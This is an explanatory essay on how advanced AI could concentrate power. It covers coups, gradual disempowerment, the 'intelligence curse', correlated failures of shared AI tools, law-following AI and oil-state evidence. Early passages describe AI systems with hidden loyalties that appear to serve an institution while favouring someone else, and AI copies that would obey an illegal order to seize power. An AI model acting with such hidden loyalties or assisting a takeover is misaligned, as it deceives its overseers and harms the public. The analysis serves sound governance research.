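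Even leaders who dismantle checks from inside the government need supporters. Davidson explained in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that they usually have to hold together a broad coalition, so they must find justifications its members can accept. These justifications limit what leaders can do. For example, a leader who has told supporters that a new police force will fight corruption may lose their support by using it against journalists. Leaders would not have to justify their orders to AI systems that simply follow instructions.

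AI could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while favouring someone else's interests, as a human spy does. Unlike a spy, a single model might do the work of thousands of officials. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over more of AI development, although detection methods will improve too.

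The remaining risk is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could gain an advantage even if AI had not yet replaced any officials or soldiers. Davidson describes the removal of checks as a contest in which each side responds to the other and a leader may suffer serious setbacks before winning. If one side has far better advice on law, strategy and public opinion, and can keep comparable AI from its opponents, the contest becomes less even. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside inspectors would examine systems more sophisticated than their own tools.

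### When nobody seeks power

People could lose their leverage without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Companies replace staff with AI because rivals that do so have lower costs. Ministries automate to save money or keep up with other countries. People turn to AI for advice and company because it is patient and always available. Each choice may make sense to the person making it, but together they could leave most people with little influence.

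Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions cannot function without human work and thought. In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output has paid for labour for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people earn money. If wages shrank to a small share of income and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to make things for people who used to live on wages.

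Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their community, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human believers.

These systems may correct one another. Governments can regulate companies that harm the public, and public opinion can turn against an oppressive government. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can also spread harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for campaigns in favour of replacing more of them, while the workers would have less money to campaign against it.

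Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but people who once financed the government would now depend on it for money. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. A law that lets the government restrict manipulative AI content might also protect people's judgement while giving the government more control over what they read.

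Gradual disempowerment does not have to lead to extreme power concentration as Stead and Hobbs define it. Control could end up spread over many automated companies and agencies, with no small group in charge. However, gradual disempowerment would make a later seizure of power easier, because fewer people would be in a position to resist. A law against misusing AI would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone misusing AI.

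Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of human participation is hard to see because nobody has lived without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much of today's good treatment of people results from that participation. Oil states are only a partial comparison because they still need people to run their offices and armies.

Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they affect whether those in charge stay in charge. AI that can replace most labour removes the financial reason. Drago and Laine call the result the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that afflicts many rentier states.

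A government might spend $10,000 on a year of schooling and later collect an extra $15,000 in taxes because the pupil earns more. If AI pushes wages down so far that the extra tax is only $2,000, that year of schooling no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still want human teachers, this does not give the government a financial reason to fund them. They expect this "intelligence curse" to be worse than the oil curse, because AI keeps improving, does not run out, and could replace the people oil states still need.

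They also suggest that a rising share of government revenue from corporate taxes could be a warning sign. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If it rose towards the shares that oil states get from oil, governments would be coming to depend on companies instead of people. The sign would be imperfect, since the share could also rise because a government had raised taxes on company profits.

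The financial reasoning is sound, but governments could still have a political reason to invest in people. A government that gains nothing financially from a school may still fund it to win an election. So in a democracy, the intelligence curse depends on whether votes still influence the government once voters no longer matter economically. Drago and Laine themselves cite Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has shared the proceeds widely.

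### Why losing one check can weaken others

Checks on power depend on one another, so losing one makes the others easier to remove. For example, voters can punish a minister for ignoring a court only if they find out, and newspapers can safely report it only if courts protect them.

Checks are more likely to fail together when the failure of one weakens the others. If three checks each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 per cent. If one failure raises the second check's chance of failing to 50 per cent, and two failures raise the third's to 80 per cent, the chance that all three fail is 4 per cent, forty times higher. These numbers are invented, but a safety estimate that treats real checks as independent could be wrong by a similar factor.

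AI's speed can weaken several checks at once, because elections, court cases and public consultations were designed around how fast people work. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) describes institutions as processing information in a cycle. Citizens send in votes, complaints and comments, officials turn them into decisions, and citizens respond to the results. AI makes complaints and comments much easier to write, but it may not help officials as much in considering them.

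Suppose an agency can read 1,000 comments a day and receives 900. If AI raises the number to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After 60 days it is 30,000, and a new comment waits a month, even if every comment is genuine and polite. Officials also learn less from a well-written comment, because they can no longer assume that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress that none of this requires full automation, so AI could weaken checks well before it replaces most workers.

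The agency could clear the backlog by using AI to read the comments, but it would then depend on the system's summaries, and therefore on whoever built the system. It might be better for officials to read a random sample of the comments themselves and compare it with the summaries.

### Reasons to expect checks to survive

A government can stop a company by breaking it up, revoking its licences or arresting its directors, and no AI company has an army to prevent this. This is a strong reply to fears about companies as long as the government can act independently. The reply is weaker if the government runs its own offices on a company's AI, because shutting down the company would also shut down part of the state. A government's power over companies also doesn't protect people from the government itself. 80,000 Hours warns that closer oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials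 to seize power.

Voters would also keep their legal rights if none of them had jobs. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is probably the best evidence against the view that governments look after only the people they need. But retired people have working children and neighbours who can strike or pay for a lawsuit on their behalf, and in a fully automated economy nobody would have a job to strike from.

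Elections could also continue but have less influence over policy. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, party insiders choose candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the big technology companies that run them. The candidates compete over who will hand out more money, while a few people decide foreign policy and investment. Voters grow richer and see little reason to complain.

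Powerful rivals have reason to resist a takeover. Forethought argues that even they would benefit from rules that stop everyone from seizing power, since nobody yet knows who will have the opportunity. But rivals can also make deals. For example, a dozen executives and officials might agree to limit one another while excluding everyone else. Fear of rivals can also make a takeover more likely, since people who expect one may try to seize power first.

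AI can help watchdogs too. A local newspaper might be able to check every contract its city has signed, a job that once took a large team of reporters. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that the falling cost of analysis and coordination may make new democratic institutions possible. The effect on power depends partly on whether watchdogs have AI as good as that of the people they watch. They still need a court, an employer or the voters to act on what they find.

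*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* raises a different objection, that Anthropic worries too much about centralised power and too little about decentralised power and weak governments. A state too weak to stop a private militia or a dangerous company does not make people free. A sensible aim is therefore a government that is strong enough to act but cannot escape control, so the design of checks matters more than how much power the government has.

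### Rebuilding the checks

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. An agent working for a government would refuse an illegal order, as a conscientious official might. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal's central innovation as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it.

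Such agents might be a stronger check than human officials in one respect. A leader whose general refuses an illegal order can look for a more willing general, but if one copy of a model refuses, other copies will tend to refuse too. For the same reason, a million copies may all comply with an illegal order, and none of them will leak it to a newspaper unless someone has designed them to report it.

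The law will not always give a clear answer. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law and then demand obedience to it. O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal only a first step. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe law-following AI as "plausibly desirable".

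Anthropic accepts that existing laws may fail to prevent harmful concentrations of power, so it also asks its models to consider legitimacy, including whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. It wants its models to see themselves as some of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, singles out encouraging models to refuse as the most striking part of Anthropic's guidance document.

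But if a government's AI refuses orders under rules that a private company wrote, the company has gained some authority over the government. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that governments that buy frontier AI transfer decisions about values from elected officials to developers. If an AI system is bound only by law, whoever makes the law can abuse the system, but giving it broader ethical discretion gives influence to whoever defines the ethics. Legislatures could reduce this problem by debating and publishing the rules for government AI themselves, though a captured legislature would write bad rules.

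Another remedy is to require several people's approval. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to take over a country. Important orders could require the consent of several senior officials, possibly with a judicial veto. A stricter approval rule stops more illegitimate orders but also blocks more legitimate ones. In the following invented example, each official wrongly approves 20 per cent of illegitimate orders and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of legitimate ones.

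| Rule | Illegitimate orders approved | Legitimate orders blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One official decides | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three officials to agree stops almost every illegitimate order but blocks more than a quarter of legitimate ones, which an army might find unacceptable. Requiring two of the three to agree stops more illegitimate orders and blocks fewer legitimate ones than relying on a single official. These results assume that the officials judge independently. If the leader appoints all three, or they all consult the same AI system, they may provide little more protection than one official would. Forethought therefore also recommends that armies use AI from several independent suppliers.

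Equal access would give courts, legislatures and auditors AI comparable to what the executive and the leading companies use. Forethought proposes making general abilities such as strategic planning as widely available as safety allows, and giving auditors, the executive and the legislature monitored access to more dangerous ones. It also wants companies to tell legislators from all major parties what their internal-only systems can do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend keeping records of decisions, which a court or auditor could then examine.

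A ministry that can run a million copies of a model will have an advantage over a parliamentary committee that can afford only a hundred copies of the same model, so the committee needs a budget for compute as well as access. Wider access also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. For systems with the most dangerous abilities, letting auditors run tests under supervision may be safer than giving every oversight body its own copy.

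Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They propose checks and balances among all four. Their approach draws attention to decisions that no person really makes any more. But an AI system cannot independently check a company that can retrain it, so someone outside the company would have to control or at least inspect any retraining.

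Forethought expects these safeguards to reduce the risk, even though a determined leader might remove any of them. A government cannot change the terms of its contract with an AI company on its own, and abolishing an approval rule would alert the people whose approval was required. Some leaders may also try to seize power only if it looks easy. These reasons are persuasive about opportunists, but less so about a leader who already controls the courts and expects no resistance.

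None of these remedies would make a government depend on its people again. An AI police officer might refuse to fire on protesters, but it would not give the government a financial reason to educate their children. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making individual AI systems do what their designers want is not enough. They suggest starting by measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Drago and Laine write that countries have escaped the resource curse in two ways, by building institutions that share the wealth and by developing industries that need people. Norway's experience suggests building these institutions early, and workers can strike for them while employers still need their labour.

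## Theory: how gains for each user can make the whole system fragile

AI can make a society more fragile even when every user benefits and nobody is trying to gain power. If all users switch to the same reliable system, each has fewer failures, but those failures are more likely to happen at the same time.

### Ten hospitals and one tool

In a hypothetical region, ten hospitals each use a different AI tool to read scans. Each tool fails on 2 per cent of days, independently of the others, so an average of 0.2 hospitals lose their tool each day. All ten hospitals then switch to a new tool that fails on only 1 per cent of days. The average halves to 0.1, but whenever the new tool fails, all ten hospitals lose it at once.

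Before the switch, the chance that exactly five of the ten tools fail on the same day is

252 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.0000007

where 252 is the number of ways to pick five hospitals out of ten. Six or more failures are so rare that they hardly change the total, so the chance of five or more is under one in a million. After the switch it is one in a hundred, about 13,000 times higher.

Whether the hospitals made a mistake depends on how many failures the region can absorb, for example by sending patients to hospitals whose tools still work.

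| Hospitals failing on the same day | Ten different tools | One shared tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or more | 67 days a year | 3.7 days a year |
| Two or more | 5.9 days a year | 3.7 days a year |
| Three or more | once in 3.2 years | 3.7 days a year |
| Four or more | once in 90 years | 3.7 days a year |
| Five or more | once in 3,700 years | 3.7 days a year |

The region is better off with the shared tool if even one or two failures cause an emergency, and with different tools if it can cope with two failures but not three. The shared tool halves the number of failures, so it does more total harm only if ten failures on one day are more than about twice as bad as ten failures on separate days. That is plausible for hospitals, because patients would have nowhere else to go, but much less plausible for a tool that writes newsletters.

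Adding a second supplier may not make a region safer. If two equally good tools serve five hospitals each, the chance that five or more hospitals fail together is 2 per cent, which is higher than with one tool. With five tools serving two hospitals each, the chance drops to about one in 100,000. Splitting a market among suppliers makes a region safer only if the region can cope when all the hospitals using one supplier fail together.

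The calculation also assumes that different tools fail independently. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a small defect in a foundation model can turn up in all the products built on it. An attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar design. If the ten original tools had different brand names but all ran in one data centre that failed on 0.1 per cent of days, the chance of losing all ten on a given day would be at least 0.1 per cent.

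### Why no hospital holds back

A hospital that switches to the new tool halves its own failures, whatever the others do. When four hospitals share the tool, the chance of five or more failures across the region on one day is 0.11 per cent. When a fifth joins, the chance rises to 1 per cent, and it stays there as more switch. The fifth hospital gets all of the benefit of its decision, while most of the extra danger falls on other hospitals' patients. Economists call this an externality, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes as a cost or benefit to a third party who takes no part in the activity.

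Once nine hospitals have switched, the tenth can't prevent a mass failure by holding out. Holding out would double its own failures, though it would usually stay open when the others failed. The region might value that a great deal, but nobody pays the hospital for it.

Individually sensible choices can leave users worse off even if nothing breaks down. In the model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two competing firms can each screen job applicants by their own methods or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other chooses, yet together they may hire worse people than if both had used their own methods. If they share a ranking, the second firm to hire takes the next person on the same list, so one mistake can hurt both firms, whereas a separate ranking would give the second firm an independent assessment.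 The paper compares this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that when each firm in such a market picks its own best source of advice, the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The proof requires that rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than in the wrong one. If rankings can be arbitrarily misleading, the loss has no limit.

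Hedden and Raghavan (2026) go further in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, arguing that shared algorithms are less of a problem than critics suppose. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm, because a job that one applicant is refused goes to another. This is a good reply about hiring, but it doesn't apply to the hospitals, because one hospital's failure does not keep another open.

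Markets can sometimes make users' choices diverge again. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models act for the shippers. The models make extremely similar choices on the first day, but prices, capacities and ratings then respond. How long the similarity lasts depends on the market's institutions. When a popular lorry company fills up, shippers have a reason to look elsewhere. Software seldom runs out of capacity, and because foundation models have economies of scale, a popular tool is more likely to get cheaper, which attracts even more users.

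### Banks that bought the same assets

Banks went through something similar before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, explain it with a model that draws partly on work by N. Beale and colleagues. Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and May was an Oxford zoologist known for his work on food webs.

The model has *N* banks and *N* kinds of asset whose values move independently. Each asset has a small probability ε of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. If every bank holds a different asset, each bank fails with probability ε, and all of them fail together with probability ε^N. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical. They then all survive or all fail, and they fail with probability

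N^N ε^N / N!

This formula follows if each asset is equally likely to end up with any value from 0 to 1, and a bank fails when the average value of its assets is below ε. With two assets, a diversified bank fails if their values add up to less than 2ε. On a graph of one value against the other, those cases form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 2ε. Its area is 2ε², as the formula gives for N = 2.

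With five banks and ε at 10 per cent, diversifying cuts each bank's chance of failing from 10 per cent to 0.026 per cent. The chance that all five fail rises from 0.001 per cent to 0.026 per cent, which is 26 times as high. But because single failures become so rare, diversifying does more harm than good only if a total collapse is more than about 400 times as bad as five separate failures. In the hospital example, the threshold was two. The model shows that diversifying makes joint failure more likely, but not that banks should avoid diversifying.

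Real banks are more exposed than those in the model, because asset values often fall together. A bank in trouble sells assets to raise cash, which lowers their price and weakens every other bank that holds them. Haldane and May write that these price falls get worse as more banks fail, whereas losses on loans between banks shrink with each round because a defaulting bank's creditors divide them.

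Before the crisis, banks had come to rely on the same kinds of funding, buy the same kinds of repackaged loans and measure their risks with the same models. It was sensible for each bank to try to spread its risks, but Haldane and May write that "Homogeneity bred fragility". As tentative evidence, they note that the five largest banks had become more concentrated and were in trouble, while the top hedge funds were less concentrated and had suffered much less. The comparison is weak because hedge funds differ from banks in many ways.

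According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected to this approach, insisting that toy models need rigorous statistical validation before anyone suggests policies based on them. He asked whether readers would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747. His objection is fair if such a model is used to set a bank's reserves. It has less force against the narrower claim that identical banks fail together, which follows from assuming they are identical.

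Banks may even have a reason to prefer failing together, because governments are likely to offer bailouts when many banks fail at once. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* cites research on these bailouts. Hospital managers could have a similar incentive. A manager has to explain why the hospital bought an unusual tool if it alone fails, but can more easily attribute a failure in all ten hospitals to bad luck.

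### Small disruptions and a final trigger

The hospital example involves a single fault, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers the effects of many different faults over a long time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI could cause such a catastrophe through a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

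The more familiar hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, involves a single overwhelming event. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes control of the world's resources. The disruption spreads quickly from one source to every part of society and meets no effective resistance. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb one area, such as the job market or the news. The disturbances then interact, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

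Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices have given attackers a way into national infrastructure, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash and people riot. Because nobody knows what to believe, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

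Damage from disruptions accumulates only if they come faster than society recovers. Suppose a city has 100 units of spare capacity, made up of money, staff and public trust. Each disruption uses up 10 units, and the city rebuilds 8 before the next. After 40 disruptions it has 20 units left. A shock of 25 units, which it could have absorbed at the start, would now overwhelm it. If the city rebuilt all 10 units each time, it could go through any number of such disruptions without becoming weaker. So the hypothesis depends on the rate of recovery, which Kasirzadeh does not estimate. Spare capacity can shrink for a long time without causing alarm. Haldane and May report that British and American banks' capital, which absorbs their losses, had been falling relative to their assets for at least 150 years.

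The idea of a sudden threshold also has some mathematical support. May showed in the 1970s that a large random network of species, each stable on its own, becomes unstable once *ma*² exceeds 1, where *m* is the average number of links per species and *a* is their average strength. With a strength of 0.4, a network with four links per species is stable (*ma*² = 0.64) and one with seven is not (1.12). Adding a few links, no stronger than the existing ones, can therefore make small disturbances grow. But societies are not random networks, and nobody has measured *m* and *a* in a society.

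Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains why a collapse might be global but not why it would be permanent, and the pandemic is also an example of recovery. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an argument that a collapse with no eventual recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh takes the complexity as a reason to monitor them and proposes computer simulations as a next step. Until someone has done that work, the accumulative hypothesis remains an argument supported by a scenario. A weaker version, in which worn-down societies suffer worse crises but eventually recover, is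 much easier to believe.

### How fragility can give people power

Grey and Segerie list power concentration among the accumulative risks, alongside mass unemployment and people's growing dependence on AI. Fragility does not automatically concentrate power, but it could contribute to it in at least three ways.

The supplier of a shared system gains leverage over its users. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million a year for an AI tool that is worth $20 million a year to it. If a rival sells an equally good tool at the same price, and switching would cost the equivalent of $1 million a year, the supplier can't raise its price above about $3 million. If there is no rival, the hospital might pay almost $20 million. The supplier could ask for patient data or political support instead of money. Leaving becomes even harder if staff have forgotten how to work without the tool.

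This step follows from ordinary bargaining theory, provided that users have no alternative and believe the supplier might withhold the service. Users would often not believe an open threat, because a company that switched off ten hospitals would probably face a court order within days, and perhaps nationalisation. It could more easily get away with gradual price rises or a clause about data.

A supplier that everyone depends on may also get special protection. Haldane and May describe banks that had become too big, too connected or too important to fail, and say that finance had often favoured "survival of the fattest rather than the fittest". A customer choosing between two AI suppliers might reasonably prefer the one the government would have to rescue, which would make that supplier bigger and a rescue even more certain. So far, this reinforcing loop is only an analogy with banking.

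A crisis can also justify emergency powers. Kasirzadeh describes a cycle in which a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with even more. Kasirzadeh also cites Lyon's work on how surveillance during the pandemic sped up the adoption of AI monitoring, which is evidence that a crisis can help a tool of control spread faster. The claims that leaders would keep such powers afterwards and use them to escape restraint are argued but not shown. A crisis can also weaken a government, because voters may blame it for the failure. Working courts and legislatures can set an end date for emergency measures.

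Finally, only the largest firms may survive a crisis. If an outage stops all sales for two months, a company with cash for one month goes bankrupt, and a company with cash for six can buy its assets. This is plausible, but the banking evidence does not establish it. The rise in American bank concentration that Haldane and May chart came before the 2008 financial crisis, so it fits better with concentration causing fragility than with fragility causing concentration. Small firms may also do better than large ones if they never adopted the system that failed.

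### Why shared systems and AI might make society safer

One shared system can be easier to defend than ten separate ones. If ten hospitals each spend $1 million a year on the security of their own tool, each tool gets a small team. If they share one tool, the same money pays for a team ten times as large, and a single patch protects all of them. Hedden and Raghavan add that faults such as discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when outcomes depend on one algorithm. But a shared tool is a more valuable target for attackers, and a faulty patch can disable every hospital that installs it. Installing each patch in one hospital first would reduce the danger from faulty patches while delaying the other hospitals by only a day.

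The more harm a joint failure does, the more reliable the shared tool has to be. If ten failures on one day are ten times as bad as ten separate ones, the shared tool does better than the original tools only if it fails on fewer than about 0.2 per cent of days. Haldane and May similarly conclude that central clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of every trade, can make a financial network simpler and safer, provided that they are extremely robust. They also suggest that the institutions whose failure would do the most damage should hold the largest reserves. An AI regulator could likewise set stricter standards for a tool used by every hospital than for the same tool used by one.

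A shared system can also include different tools. Hedden and Raghavan show that combining several algorithms into one can work at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt whether this is practical. It could also make outages much rarer. If three tools each failed independently on 2 per cent of days, and any one of them could do the work, the shared system would fail on about 0.0008 per cent of days. But the hospitals would have to pay for all three, and the software that switches between them would be a new point of failure.

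AI can strengthen resilience more directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. AI agents can find unknown software flaws so that developers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Google's agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025. AI could also help rewrite old, insecure code, detect disease outbreaks early and speed up disaster response. In the city example, such uses would make each disruption smaller or let the city rebuild more between disruptions, and either could stop the damage from accumulating.

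Many of these abilities also help attackers. An agent that finds flaws for a developer can find them for a criminal, and the outcome depends partly on whether defenders install patches before attackers use the flaws. Bengio and colleagues cite a biosecurity study that found attackers currently have the advantage and that AI may increase it. They also say there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against risks from AI.

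Protecting one area may achieve little if another stays weak. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with an excellent backup for its AI tool might still have to close if the ambulance service had no backup.

Users also tend to buy too little resilience. If a backup system costs $3 million and is worth $1 million to each of a region's ten hospitals, it is worth buying, but no hospital will buy it alone. Bengio and colleagues list ways to change this, including tax credits, government purchasing, liability rules and insurance. Little money was available when they wrote. The UK AI Security Institute had awarded grants of up to £4 million in total for projects to protect societal systems, while the data-centre project Stargate involved pledges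 of $500 billion over four years. If governments leave this work to the few companies with the best AI, the protection may be good, but everyone's defences will depend on the same suppliers.

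## History: oil states, coups and mass armies

If rulers share power because they need people's taxes, obedience and military service, they should share less of it once they no longer need these things. Political scientists have studied several situations relevant to this idea. Oil has freed some governments from having to tax their people. Officers planning a coup have had to win over other officers. Industrial-age governments needed millions of soldiers and workers.

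### Oil money and democracy

A rentier state is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its reliance on oil by the value of its fuel exports as a share of GDP. Ross then used a regression to estimate how the score five years later varied with oil reliance, holding constant the country's income, religion, OECD membership and earlier score. Each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports went with a score about 0.035 points lower. In Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, fuel exports were about 45 per cent of GDP in 1995, which implies a score roughly 1.5 points lower.

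Some of Ross's other results fit the argument from cooperation. Food and other farm exports, which take many workers and bring the state little money, did not make countries less democratic. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies tended to be more democratic. But accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent, so low taxation seems to explain only a modest part of it. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but Ross found no sign that they had more soldiers relative to their workforce.

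A correlation like this can arise even if oil has no effect. A region may be undemocratic because of its long history of monarchy and also happen to have oil. Researchers can control for causes that never change by comparing each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. Ross tried this and reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. But reliance on oil changes slowly in most countries, so this method discards much of the evidence.

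Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, applied fixed effects to a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006, and found no resource curse. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in only eight of them and to improve in 19.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and objected first to the period it covered. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry. By one estimate the paper cites, their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Andersen and Ross also found no strong evidence of a curse before the late 1970s. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democracies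 at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

Their other objection was that Haber and Menaldo compared oil states with their own past rather than with countries without oil. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while those of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 50. The oil state has become more democratic, but oil may have held its score back by 20 points.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the turning point is 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is 1984. Andersen and Ross also accept that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

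Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that a general curse exists even after 1980. They point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and argue that any curse is largely limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Ross's original results partly support this. Accounting for the peninsula's separate history cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60 per cent, though the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

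Data from the peninsula may also lead researchers to overstate how much oil helps autocrats stay in power, because the data omit monarchies that did not survive as separate countries. Suppose eight small monarchies exist in 1900. The four with oil become independent countries, and larger neighbours absorb the other four. A modern list of countries then contains four small monarchies, all with oil, even if oil did nothing to keep their rulers in power. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that something like this happened on the Arabian Peninsula. Once they correct for it, they find that oil has a negligible effect on how long autocracies last. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* describes a similar history in Brunei.

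Evidence from countries whose oil was running out is harder to explain in this way. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries in which oil production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved with the average trend for the group. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above that trend, or about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, as one would expect if rulers needed their people again. A country's colonial history can't explain a change that begins in the year its oil production peaks. Some other event might have coincided with the peak, but this would have had to happen in many countries and in different decades.

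### Democracies that stayed democratic

Norway has an enormous oil income and has remained a democracy. The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) estimates the state's net cash flow from petroleum at 686 billion kroner in 2026, or about 120,000 kroner per inhabitant. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues*, this money goes into a fund that held about 19,800 billion kroner at the end of 2024, and a fiscal rule lets the government spend from it without using up the capital.

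The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl attributes Norway's success to institutions and wealth that it had before it found oil. But Norway has also relied on oil much less than the extreme cases. In Ross's figures, its fuel exports were 13 per cent of GDP in 1995, against 46 per cent in Kuwait, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can manage a windfall, but not what would happen if its government no longer needed taxpayers. Botswana is in some ways a better test, because it has held regular elections since independence in 1966 even though mineral exports made up 35 per cent of its GDP in Ross's data.

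A natural experiment in Brazil gives firmer evidence that institutions matter. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studied about 950 municipalities that receive royalties from offshore oil under a fixed formula. Mayors cannot change their town's location or the world oil price, so the windfalls are close to random. The windfalls helped incumbents win re-election mainly where local institutions were weak. Incumbents there spent more on public jobs, administration and campaigns. The towns belong to a national democracy, though, so the study cannot show how a windfall affects a national government that controls the courts and the army.

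Oil does not explain everything that happens in an oil state, as Guyana shows. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and oil already provides over 37 per cent of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party refused for five months to accept that it had lost an election. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) traces the crisis to ethnic division and winner-take-all politics, both of which existed long before the oil was found. Guyana has had oil revenue for only a few years, so a resource curse could still develop.

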